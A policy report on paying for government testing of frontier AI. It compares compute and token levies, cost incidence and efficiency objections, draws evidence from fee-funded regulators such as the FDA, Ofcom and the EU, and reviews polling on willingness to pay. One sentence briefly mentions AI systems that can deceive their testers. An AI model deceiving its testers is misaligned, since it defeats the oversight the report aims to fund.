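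A levy with a fixed rate would soon raise the wrong amount. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Gan. If the whole industry's spending grew that fast, a rate that raised $84 million in one year would raise more than $300 million in the next. A law could avoid this by setting the total to be raised and recalculating the rate each year, as a regulatory assessment does.

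### How the bases differ

| Base | Who measures it | Who pays first | Main ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | Chip sellers, through invoices | The buyer | Installing or renting chips abroad |
| Chip-hours | Data center operators | The company renting the chips, or their owner | Renting abroad, or owning chips if the levy covers only rentals |
| Training FLOP | Developers, through their own logs | The developer | Training abroad, distillation, more efficient algorithms |
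| Electricity | Power companies, through meters | The data center operator | Moving, generating power on site, more efficient chips |
| Tokens sold | AI companies, through billing systems | The AI company or its customer | In-house use, running open models on one's own chips |
| Revenue | Accountants and tax authorities | The AI company | Bundling AI with other products, booking sales abroad |

A levy on chips is the easiest to collect, but the buyer pays once, whether the chip is used to train a frontier model or sits idle. The levy misses chips already installed, and it could also miss US companies that rent chips abroad.

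A levy on chip-hours would cover existing chips. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on purchases of data center computing reaches both training and running models, but that large companies could escape it by building their own data centers. The law could also tax a company's use of its own chips. Since that use has no sale price, the tax would have to be a fixed amount per unit, such as half a cent per chip-hour. An hour on an old chip would then be taxed as much as an hour on a new one that does several times the work.

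Training FLOP is the levy base closest to what worries regulators, but it is also the easiest to shrink. For example, a company can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose a developer trained a large model abroad with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then used it to train a small one at home with 10²⁵ FLOP. At 1%, it would owe about $139,000 instead of $6.9 million, even if the small model could do most of the same work. A law could close this gap by charging for any model that a company offers in the country, wherever it was trained, but the developer would still report the training compute from its own records.

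A levy on every kind of training would affect many companies that don't build frontier models. Faivre and Cen point out that almost all businesses that build on someone else's model train it further for their own purposes. Taxing this further training would encourage them to skip it, even where it would make the model more reliable.

Data centers' electricity use is already metered, and Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to it, according to Faivre and Cen. Bornstein and Bedi cite a 2024 proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin for a tax of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the 69-million-hour training run would use about 97 million kilowatt-hours. The tax would be about $5 million, or 3.6% of the run's rental cost. Bornstein and Bedi object that such a tax would penalize data centers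 that run on clean power and encourage companies to relocate. Like Warren's data center tax, the tax would also fall on computing unrelated to AI.

Revenue is simple to audit, and companies owe a revenue tax even in years when they make no profit. But revenue is a poor measure of risk. A company that gives away a powerful model, or includes it free in a search engine, may create as much need for testing as one that sells access, but would owe little or nothing.

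### Who bears the cost in the end

A company that pays a compute levy may pass the cost on to others. Faivre and Cen explain that who bears the levy depends on how easily buyers and sellers can change what they do. If a developer's customers could switch to a cheap foreign model, the developer could not raise its prices, so its shareholders would bear the levy. If customers had no good alternative, they would bear most of it.

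The choice of tax base also affects how quickly prices rise. A token tax adds to the cost of every sale, so sellers have an immediate reason to charge more. A levy on a training run is a one-time cost that doesn't change the developer's most profitable price once the model exists. Shareholders therefore bear the levy at first, and customers pay later if developers respond by training fewer or smaller models.

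Data center charges can be passed on at more stages. An operator that pays an electricity tax can raise its rental prices, and the AI developer renting the chips and businesses using the model can then raise theirs. Faivre and Cen warn that the burden could end up on low-income users and small companies. Higher prices are part of how a tax discourages a harmful activity, but they are a drawback when the aim is to raise $84 million. That drawback is minor when the charge is under a cent per million tokens.

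### Taxing tokens

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, support token taxes only on final use by consumers rather than businesses. The tax would work like the value-added taxes common outside the United States. A law firm would pay tax on the AI services it bought but claim the money back, and a private client would pay tax on the firm's bill. This avoids taxing the same computing repeatedly as it passes between businesses.

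Irwin and colleagues adopt the same rule. In their example, a 10% tax on $1 of tokens costs the AI company 10 cents, but a chatbot that one business sells to another goes untaxed. They would also exempt AI companies with revenue below a set threshold. Excluding business use makes sense for a general tax but suits a safety levy poorly. If businesses accounted for 80% of a developer's sales, the rate on the remaining 20% would have to be five times as high to raise the same amount as a levy on all sales, and the regulator would have the same work to do.

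Much of their paper is about enforcement. An AI company could report fewer tokens to the tax authority than it billed to customers. It could also split the same text into tokens in different ways, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or hide the tokens that a model uses while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running the model should check the count in up to three steps:

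1. The cloud company keeps its own logs of token use, and the tax authority compares them with the developer's report.
2. If nobody can verify the count, the developer pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. The idea comes from Norway's taxation of oil companies.
3. If that also fails, outside auditors examine how the model generated its output.

Irwin and colleagues concede that the methods for the first two steps don't work yet. For now, a token tax would depend on the third step, which requires developers to show auditors their most valuable secrets. There may also be no independent party to do the checking, since some companies, such as Google, both develop models and own the data centers. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to companies that do both.

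Their version of the tax may need less of this machinery than they suggest. It is a percentage of the bill, so an auditor could calculate it from sales records without counting tokens. Token counts matter for a tax that charges a fixed amount per million tokens, which has another weakness. As National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* points out, some models use far more tokens than others for the same task, so the tax would depend heavily on which model a business chose.

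A bigger gap in a token tax is computing that produces no sale. A company that runs a freely available model on its own chips buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest tracing such companies through an international registry of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, but a government with a reliable chip registry could tax the chips instead. A token tax also misses the computing that developers do for themselves, which is most of the total at the leading developer whose accounts Gan examined. This computing includes training new models, the activity that most needs testing.

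Irwin and colleagues still prefer tokens to FLOP as a measure of economic value. Suppose a developer halves the number of operations its model needs to write 1,000 tokens of website code. The code replaces as much human work as before, but a FLOP tax on it would fall by half while a token tax would stay the same. This is a good argument for taxing tokens if the tax is meant to replace lost income tax. It matters less for a levy designed to raise a fixed total, because the rate would rise to make up the difference. Irwin and colleagues accept that FLOP may be easier to audit, and they are open to combining the two.

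### Matching the base to the purpose

Faivre and Cen recommend choosing a levy's base according to where the harm arises. Strain on the electricity grid grows with each use of a model, so a charge close to the customer can reduce that strain. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has been released without safeguards, so a charge on the developer makes more sense in that case. If the levy is meant to pay for oversight, its base only has to identify the companies that create the need for it.

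Faivre and Cen also consider taxing unusually high profits to reach the companies that gain most from large models. They favor this partly because companies might restructure to avoid a threshold based on training compute or model size. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no profits to tax, so the money would come from companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft. A profits tax could therefore collect nothing from several of the developers whose models CAISI tests.

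They also suggest defining AI activity by companies' own marketing. If a company told customers that it was selling an AI product, all of its data center work could be taxable. Tax officials would not have to decide which servers were doing AI, and companies would have less reason to exaggerate their claims. But a company could easily avoid the tax by keeping the product and dropping the label.

### The objection that a levy wastes output

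Economists have a general objection to taxing things that businesses use to make other things. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government that can tax final consumption should not tax these inputs. Suppose a company can prepare a report with $100 of computing or $110 of staff time. A 20% compute levy would raise the cost of the computing to $120, so the company would use staff instead. The report would take $10 more in resources to produce, and the government would collect nothing. A tax on the finished report would raise money without changing how the company made it.

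Korinek and Lockwood think compute taxes would distort investment for now and are more suitable for a distant economy in which autonomous AI systems own much of the wealth and keep reinvesting it, so that taxes on human consumption no longer raise enough. In a simple model of that economy, the best annual tax on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly around 4%. In *Future tax policy*, a short version of the paper, Korinek discloses an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and says the company had no input into the analysis.

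Albrecht is blunter in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, arguing that the tax would discourage the data center investment that makes AI cheaper and more widely available. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns of slower innovation and weaker American competitiveness. These critics mainly oppose a tax large enough to slow AI or to replace lost taxes on wages. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) traces that idea to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal to tax robots.

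Supporters of a safety levy have two replies. The first is that corrective taxes are an exception to the Diamond–Mirrlees result, which assumes that prices already reflect the harm an activity does to other people. Korinek and Lockwood agree that taxing such harm can make an economy more efficient. They also note that their paper leaves out AI's social harms and existential risks, so it doesn't rule out a corrective levy. But the exception covers a compute levy only to the extent that compute is a good measure of the harm.

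The other reply is that a levy to fund testing would be too small to waste much. At 1%, the computing for the report would cost $101, still less than the staff time. Korinek and Lockwood note that the cost of such distortions tends to grow with the square of the tax rate. If companies bought 1% less compute whenever its price rose by 1%, the standard approximation for the loss would be

loss ≈ ½ × rate² × spending on compute

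With $8.4 billion of spending, a 1% levy would raise about $84 million and waste about $420,000, or half a cent per dollar raised. The 6% levy that ten training runs would require would waste about 3 cents per dollar, and a 20% levy would waste about 10 cents.

The two replies support different levies. A charge too small to distort companies' decisions is also too small to correct them, since no developer would cancel a $139 million training run over $1.4 million. Gordon and Patel similarly argue that an AI tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. A small levy is therefore best defended as a way to pay for testing. Changing how developers behave would require a much higher rate, and the Diamond–Mirrlees objection is more serious at that rate.

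In Gan's model, a small levy would barely slow AI progress. Gan assumes that AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to surpassing top human experts, and that progress depends on the square root of research compute. Halving the share of compute that goes to research would delay the end of that period by 4.1 months. By the same formula, a levy that reduced research compute by 1% would delay it by less than two days.

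Whether a levy would drive training abroad also depends on the rate. A company deciding where to train compares taxes and the prices of electricity, chips and land. If another country offered computing at a 5% discount, the company would save about $7 million on the example run, five times the levy.

Compute also already receives favorable tax treatment. Ramzanali lists state sales tax exemptions for data centers and faster federal write-offs for equipment, and reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The $84 million would be about 0.1% of that. These tax breaks only partly answer the objection, because Diamond and Mirrlees's result implies that business equipment should be exempt from sales tax.

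### Whether more expensive compute makes AI safer

A levy high enough to matter might raise or lower developers' own spending on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) sets out in full the model behind *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*. In this model, developers in a race divide their compute between safety and performance. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win, and more safety makes a disaster less likely. A disaster wipes out the winner's prize and can harm everyone.

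In their model, performance p and safety s are

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here X_p and X_s are the compute used for performance and for safety, and A and B measure how productive the developer is at each. The exponents α and β show how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and the exponent θ shows how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means that it avoids one nine times out of ten.

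If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ), so it rises if the exponent is positive and falls if it is negative. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, a higher compute price increases safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. This means more expensive compute helps only when growth makes systems harder to control faster than the extra safety work can offset.

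If α and β are both 0.5, quadrupling compute doubles performance, and the dividing line is θ = 1. Suppose higher prices lead a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster to halve both kinds of spending. That chance rises to about 91.5% if θ is 1.5 and falls to about 88.3% if θ is 0.5. A levy that reduced both kinds of spending by 1% would move the chance up or down by about 0.02 percentage points, depending on θ. These figures keep the division between safety and performance fixed, but developers in the full model can change that too.

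Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and found that the rule held each time, but they did not prove it mathematically. Nobody knows the real value of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew. This suggests that safety could sometimes keep up, but it is weak evidence about systems that can deceive their testers.

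Exempting smaller companies could also make AI development less safe, according to the model. A levy that only the leading developer pays makes compute relatively cheaper for its rivals and narrows its lead. When safety is hard to combine with performance, Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the weaker competitor is worse than subsidizing the stronger one, because a close race pressures both to cut corners. A 1% levy would hardly affect the race, but a 30% levy with a high threshold might.

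*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that changing the price of compute is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Faivre and Cen discuss a similar exemption for companies whose models do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that a company might learn to pass them without reducing the underlying risk.

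Bornstein and Bedi suggest a deposit, which the government would return with interest after a set period if the model had caused no safety problems. On the $139 million training run, a 5% deposit would be about $7 million. Unlike a flat levy, the deposit would give developers a financial reason to prevent safety problems, but it could tempt them to hide incidents. And if no model caused safety problems, the government would return all the money and have none left to pay its testers.

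## Evidence from regulators funded by the industries they oversee

Many regulators already charge companies for most or all of the cost of overseeing them. New York won't start charging AI developers under the RAISE Act until 2027, so the evidence on how such charges work comes from other industries.

| Regulator | Who pays | Share of costs that fees cover | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), drug review | Drug companies | About two-thirds of the human drugs program | $4.68 million per application with clinical data (fiscal 2026) |
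| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Reactor owners and other license holders | Nearly everything except activities that Congress excludes | $318 per staff hour, plus roughly $5 million a year per reactor (fiscal 2025) |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | About 40,000 financial firms | All | About £780 million (2025/26) |
| Ofcom, UK online safety | More than 40 internet companies | All, from 2026/27 | Expected rate of 0.02% to 0.03% of relevant worldwide revenue |
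| European Commission, very large platforms | Owners of about two dozen platforms and search engines | All estimated costs | €58.2 million charged in 2024 |

### Drugs, nuclear power and finance

Drug companies accepted fees in 1992 because they wanted faster reviews. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, a company pays when it applies for approval, and the amount doesn't depend on whether the FDA approves the drug. The company also pays about $442,000 a year for each approved product. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines. It now aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six, usually counted from the end of a 60-day initial check.

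The FDA can collect fees from drug companies only if Congress also spends a minimum amount of tax money on drug review. Without this rule, Congress could cut the tax money by as much as the fees brought in, and the FDA would have no more reviewers than before. The fee law expires every five years, next in September 2027, and the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry before each renewal.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills applicants $318 an hour for its staff's time, so a license review that takes 10,000 hours costs $3.18 million. Annual fees on license holders cover most of the remaining budget. Hourly billing makes companies pay for the work they cause, but it also discourages them from consulting the regulator early and burdens new companies. Congress therefore lowered the rate for developers of advanced reactors, who have paid $148 an hour since October 2025.

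Congress still appropriates the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget each year, even though the agency charges fees. The budget was $944 million in fiscal 2025, and the fees repay the Treasury.

The FCA receives no tax money. It raises its budget from the firms it regulates, dividing the total among groups of firms in similar lines of business and then within each group, mostly by size. The average firm pays less than £20,000 a year, although large banks pay far more. Since 2012 Britain's financial regulators have had to pass fines to the Treasury after deducting their enforcement costs, so the FCA can't expand its budget by fining more firms.

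### Faster drug reviews and their effect on safety

Drug reviews became much faster after 1992. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. User fees paid for many more reviewers, which seems to be the main reason. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003) that additional staff shortened reviews whether the money came from companies or taxpayers.

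The evidence is less clear on whether faster reviews let through more drugs that are dangerous. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the deadline group. For example, if 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 10% of the deadline group would be. The odds of a later "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

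Withdrawals are rare, so the estimates were imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal result ran from 1.3 to 27.8, which in the same example means a withdrawal rate of under 3% to about 36% for the deadline group. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that they found no significant link after correcting them. Carpenter's team reanalyzed the data and still found more problems in the deadline group, and a larger 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

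Studies of review speed in general also disagree. *The Risk We Bear* (Olson, 2008) linked shorter reviews to more reports of serious side effects. *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) found no such link after adjusting for how widely patients used each drug and other factors. The Government Accountability Office found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% of those approved in 1985–1992 to 3.5% of those approved in 1993–2000.

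Faster reviews may have done some harm, but they also gave patients useful drugs sooner. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the fee program saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper limit on the harm was about 56,000 years of life, which assumes the program caused every year lost to the withdrawn drugs. The estimate of the benefits is less certain than the change in approval times because it relies on converting economic gains into years of life.

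Carpenter's results are evidence about the effects of deadlines, not of industry funding, since Congress could set deadlines for an agency funded entirely by taxes or charge fees without setting deadlines. But companies that pay for a review want to know when it will end. AI developers release models every few months, so they would probably ask for much shorter deadlines than drug companies have, and a two-week test could miss a problem that takes six weeks to find.

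Limits on how an agency can spend industry fees can also distort its work. For the first ten years that the FDA collected drug fees, it could spend them only on reviewing applications, not on monitoring drugs already in use. Congress relaxed this limit in 2002 and again in 2007. A levy that paid only for testing AI models before release would leave the same gap, since some problems appear only when many people use a model.

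### Ofcom's online safety fees

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social media, search and pornography services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The companies that run these services must pay for Ofcom's work. *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act* describes the aim as making the system "cost neutral to the exchequer", so that taxpayers pay nothing overall.

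A company pays if its "qualifying worldwide revenue" is at least £250 million a year, unless it earns less than £10 million from UK users. Only revenue connected with the regulated parts of its services counts. Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) explains that Ofcom divides its total cost by the combined revenue of all the paying companies, and charges each one the resulting percentage of its revenue. If Ofcom collects too much or too little, it adjusts the next year's fees.

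Ofcom suggested a rate of 0.02% to 0.03% of qualifying revenue for planning purposes, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. At that rate, a company just above the threshold would owe £50,000 to £75,000, and one with £100 billion of qualifying revenue would owe £20 million to £30 million.

Counting only the relevant revenue avoids charging a conglomerate for unrelated products, a problem that New York has yet to address, but the figures take more work to check. Companies must divide mixed revenue on a "just and reasonable basis", and a senior manager must confirm that the evidence is accurate and complete. In the first year, some companies did not supply the recommended evidence, and Ofcom had to use its legal powers to request more. An AI regulator would face similar questions about how to divide the revenue of a search engine that shows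 an AI-written answer above its advertisements.

The system also took three years to start. The act became law in October 2023, and Ofcom sent its first invoices in October 2026. Until then, it paid for the work out of money it collects for the use of radio frequencies. Ofcom's *Section 400 Accounts 2025-2026* show that it kept £155.1 million of that money in 2025/26, mainly for managing radio frequencies and for online safety. *Recovery of OFCOM's initial costs*, a schedule of the act, requires Ofcom to recover its start-up costs from internet companies through additional fees. A new AI office with no other income would need tax money until its first fees came in.

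Meta challenged the fees before the first invoices went out. It wants Ofcom to base the fees on UK revenue instead of worldwide revenue. At a hearing in October 2026, its lawyer said that Ofcom's approach could leave "companies such as Meta bearing the vast majority of Ofcom's costs" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court*). Ofcom replied that it had "struck a careful balance". Alexandros Antoniou, a media law lecturer whom Stanciuc quotes, thought that Meta's broadest argument would be hard to sustain. The court had not ruled by October 30 (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*).

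Meta has a point that large companies also pay for the oversight of small ones. More than 100,000 services fall under the act, but only a little over 40 companies notified Ofcom that they might owe fees. However, Ofcom concentrates on well-known services. *Making life safer online* (Griffiths, 2026) reports that Ofcom directly supervises 40 of them, so the companies that pay the most probably also cause much of the work.

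### The EU fee on very large platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and charges their owners an annual fee. It divides its estimated costs by the number of services, then adjusts each service's share according to its number of users. If supervision cost €60 million and there were 20 services, each service's share would start at €3 million, and a service with twice the average number of users would owe about €6 million.

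A company's fee cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year (European Commission, 2023). A company with a €10 billion profit would owe at most €5 million, and a company with a loss would owe nothing. Meta complained in 2024 that this left profitable companies paying for the supervision of unprofitable ones. In 2024 the Commission charged €58.2 million in total for its work in 2025, according to europe.pub.

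Meta and TikTok sued over their 2023 fees, and on September 10, 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The dispute was about how the Commission had counted users. It had used data from outside analytics companies, including Sensor Tower and Similarweb, according to the court's judgment in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). The court objected that the Commission had attached the counting method to its decisions about individual companies, though it did not reject the method itself. Because the method was essential to calculating the fee, the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

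The companies still had to pay, because the court found no error in their obligation for 2023 and kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). This gave the Commission time to adopt the method properly and issue new decisions. Meta expected its 2024 fee to be €11 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025), a trivial amount for a company of its size.

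The Commission has been slow to settle how to count users. Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* that it made the task a lower priority in February 2026. By November 10 it had still not adopted a delegated act under the Digital Services Act's article on counting users, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). If neither side appealed, the court's 12-month period would have ended later that month.

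The method used to count a platform's users can make a large difference to the total. The owner of Stripchat, a pornography platform, counted about 31 million monthly users by excluding people who viewed one page and left. The Commission thought its data already excluded most of these visitors, and counted about 62 million. In October 2026 the General Court held that the Commission was entitled to reject the company's adjustment. The case was about whether Stripchat was large enough for the strictest rules, but doubling a platform's user count would also roughly double its fee.

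A levy on training compute would invite the same kind of dispute, because developers have no fully standardized way to count operations. If legislators put the counting method in the law, or told the regulator to adopt it as a general rule before billing anyone, developers would have less to challenge later.

### Whether regulators favor companies that pay them

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Fees could encourage it in two ways. The regulator might be lenient with a company whose payments it needs, or it might let the industry set its priorities if companies support the fees in return.

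The clearest example of the risk is the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks and was funded by their fees. If a bank changed its charter to move to another regulator, the agency lost that bank's fees. Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue, according to a Senate investigation. Examiners repeatedly found serious problems with the bank's mortgages, but the agency did little to force changes. Washington Mutual's collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history, and Congress abolished the agency two years later. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, a wider study of US banking by Kisin and Manela, also found evidence that regulators were more lenient with banks that paid higher fees.

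In 2001, NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a desire to reduce the owner's financial losses had largely driven the delay. The owner could not have taken its fees to another regulator, so sympathy for the company explains the delay better than fear of losing those fees.

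Tax funding doesn't prevent capture either. The Federal Aviation Administration does not depend on fees from aircraft manufacturers, yet it let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. One of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. The FAA had relied on Boeing partly because it had too few experts of its own, a shortage that fees could have reduced.

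So far, Ofcom does not appear to be afraid of the companies that fund it. In February 2026 it demanded detailed data on harmful content from Meta, TikTok and X, and in October the High Court rejected their claim that the demands were disproportionate. Ofcom also opened its first formal investigation of Meta under the Online Safety Act that month. Over 18 months it opened 40 investigations and imposed £7 million in penalties, most of which companies have not yet paid, according to Mondaq's *Challenging Ofcom Under The Online Safety Act*. This evidence is encouraging but early, because companies received their first fee invoices only in October 2026.

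These cases suggest that the rules for paying matter more than the fact that companies pay. A fee is safer if a company owes it regardless of what the regulator decides and cannot avoid it by choosing another regulator. New York's assessment meets both conditions, since every large developer that operates in the state owes it. An AI testing office that had to attract developers as paying customers would lack these protections.

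The FDA's negotiations with drug companies are harder to fix, because the agency needs industry support to renew its fees every five years. Since 2007 the law has required the FDA to consult patient and consumer groups during the negotiations and publish minutes of its meetings with the industry. Outsiders can see what companies ask for, but companies still have far more staff to send to the meetings.

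### Compulsory fees and voluntary gifts

A company can attach conditions to a gift or stop giving. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health ended a $100 million study of whether a daily alcoholic drink is good for the heart. Alcohol companies had pledged about two-thirds of the money. An internal review found that agency staff had secretly sought the companies' support, and that their early discussions seemed to steer the study toward a favorable result. If the government had taxed alcohol companies to pay for the study, scientists would have had no reason to make its design attractive to the companies.

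OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the money for AISI's Alignment Project, a larger share than Washington Mutual paid toward its regulator's budget. That does not mean OpenAI influenced the awards, and the project funds research rather than supervising companies. But AISI also tests OpenAI's models, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with a donor. AI companies have also given Britain free use of their models, which raises the same concern.

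Company money can support independent research if the companies don't control it. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has received about half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle manufacturers since 1980. Its scientists choose and review the research. Industry groups had attacked two major studies that linked air pollution to early deaths, but the institute's reanalysis, published in 2000, largely confirmed them. Joint funding from government and industry could work similarly for AI safety research, although voluntary contributors can stop paying.

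### When only a few companies pay

An industry with few payers is easy to bill but likely to dispute the fee. Halving the average FCA firm's fee would save it less than £10,000, which would cover little of the cost of a lawsuit. A company that owes Ofcom £20 million could save millions every year by getting the formula changed. Meta, TikTok and Google have filed five court cases over the EU fee.

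If the law fixes the total, one company's victory becomes its competitors' cost. Suppose Ofcom had to collect £25 million from three companies.

| Company | Worldwide revenue | UK revenue | Fee by worldwide revenue | Fee by UK revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £80 billion | £2 billion | £20 million | £10 million |
| B | £10 billion | £1.5 billion | £2.5 million | £7.5 million |
| C | £10 billion | £1.5 billion | £2.5 million | £7.5 million |

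Basing the fees on UK revenue instead would halve A's fee and triple those of B and C, but Ofcom would still receive £25 million. Ofcom therefore has less to lose from such a dispute than the companies do, unless a court orders refunds before it can send new bills.

A cap on fees can leave a regulator short of money, because other sources may not make up the difference. Suppose a US testing office cost $84 million and copied the EU's cap of 0.05% of net income. A developer with a $100 billion profit would owe at most $50 million, and developers that made losses would owe nothing. If that developer were the only profitable one, the office would be at least $34 million short. A cap based on revenue would work better.

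Companies can also leave the industry, so fewer remain to fund its regulator. The United States had 104 operating nuclear reactors in 2012, and owners closed more than a dozen over the next decade. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not cut its costs at the same pace, because much of its work does not depend on the number of reactors. After the industry complained, a 2019 law capped the annual fee for each reactor at its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. The cap protected the remaining owners, but the NRC had to find savings or taxpayers had to cover any shortfall.

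If AI developers split the regulator's budget equally and two of them merged, the others would owe more, even though the regulator might have just as many models to test. Basing fees on revenue would largely solve this, because the merged company would owe about as much as the two did before. If a developer went bankrupt after the regulator had hired staff for the year, the regulator would need a reserve or a temporary government payment to keep its staff.

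## Surveys, experiments and votes on willingness to pay

Most Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI and want the government to check the most powerful models. Pollsters rarely ask them whether they would pay for it. Jones calculated willingness to pay from the value governments place on a life, not from surveys about AI.

### Worry about AI

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 US adults, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. A year later, 56% of 1,007 likely voters were more concerned and 18% were more excited, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

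Voters who worry about AI don't necessarily treat it as a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which about 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports a similar pattern for extinction from any cause, based on five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. People thought society should devote far more resources to preventing it, but said the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority.

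*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared 400 US voters with 120 AI experts and found that the voters rated AI risks as both more likely and more harmful than the experts did. If voters offered to pay a lot for AI safety, part of that amount would reflect their higher estimate of the risk.

### Support for rules and testing

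The AI Policy Institute asked the same group of voters eight questions about federal oversight. Support ranged from 59% for government testing focused on national security to 78% for mandatory safety measures when the only alternative was no regulation. In a survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% of all respondents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

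In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 64% of voters supported establishing CAISI in law, 17% opposed it and 20% were unsure. The question included an argument against the idea, based on bureaucracy and government influence over the industry, not cost. None of the institute's questions mentioned a tax or any other cost to the respondent. A voter could support the law without wanting CAISI to get more than its current $10 million.

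Many respondents are also judging institutions they have just learned about. Only 9% of Australians had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute or National AI Plan, according to Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026). After reading a short description, most respondents thought these could be effective.

Some pollsters mention a drawback of regulation. Gallup found that 80% of US adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% would reduce the rules to speed it up. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed preferred stricter regulation even if it meant losing the lead in AI to China. In Britain, 89% of 1,928 adults put safety before speed, according to Global Government Forum. The whole country would share these drawbacks,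 and respondents may not expect to notice them, so someone who would accept slower progress might still refuse a $50 tax.

### Questions about money

In a 2025 survey of 2,519 Americans by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), about 61% supported AI research, but only 46.5% supported federal funding for it. The questions covered AI research in general, so the results may understate support for safety research. Someone who opposes subsidizing a rich industry might still want the government to test its products.

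Other surveys ask about taxing AI companies. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults could choose any of seven policies. The most popular, chosen by 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centers to fund a dividend for all Americans. This is some evidence that people want the companies to pay, but it doesn't measure what respondents would give up themselves, because the plan would send them money. The other 60% didn't necessarily oppose the tax, since they may just have preferred other policies on the list.

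Campaign groups sometimes ask leading survey questions. For its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2025), Tech Oversight told voters that data centers raise energy bills, cause pollution and use billions in taxpayer funding, then asked whether "Big Tech, not taxpayers" should pay the data centers' true cost. The wording implied that anyone who disagreed wanted taxpayers to pay.

Most people would rather someone else paid the tax. In YouGov's *Taxes* (2026), which was not about AI, 63% of Americans said the wealthy pay too little tax, and 40% said they themselves pay more than their fair share.

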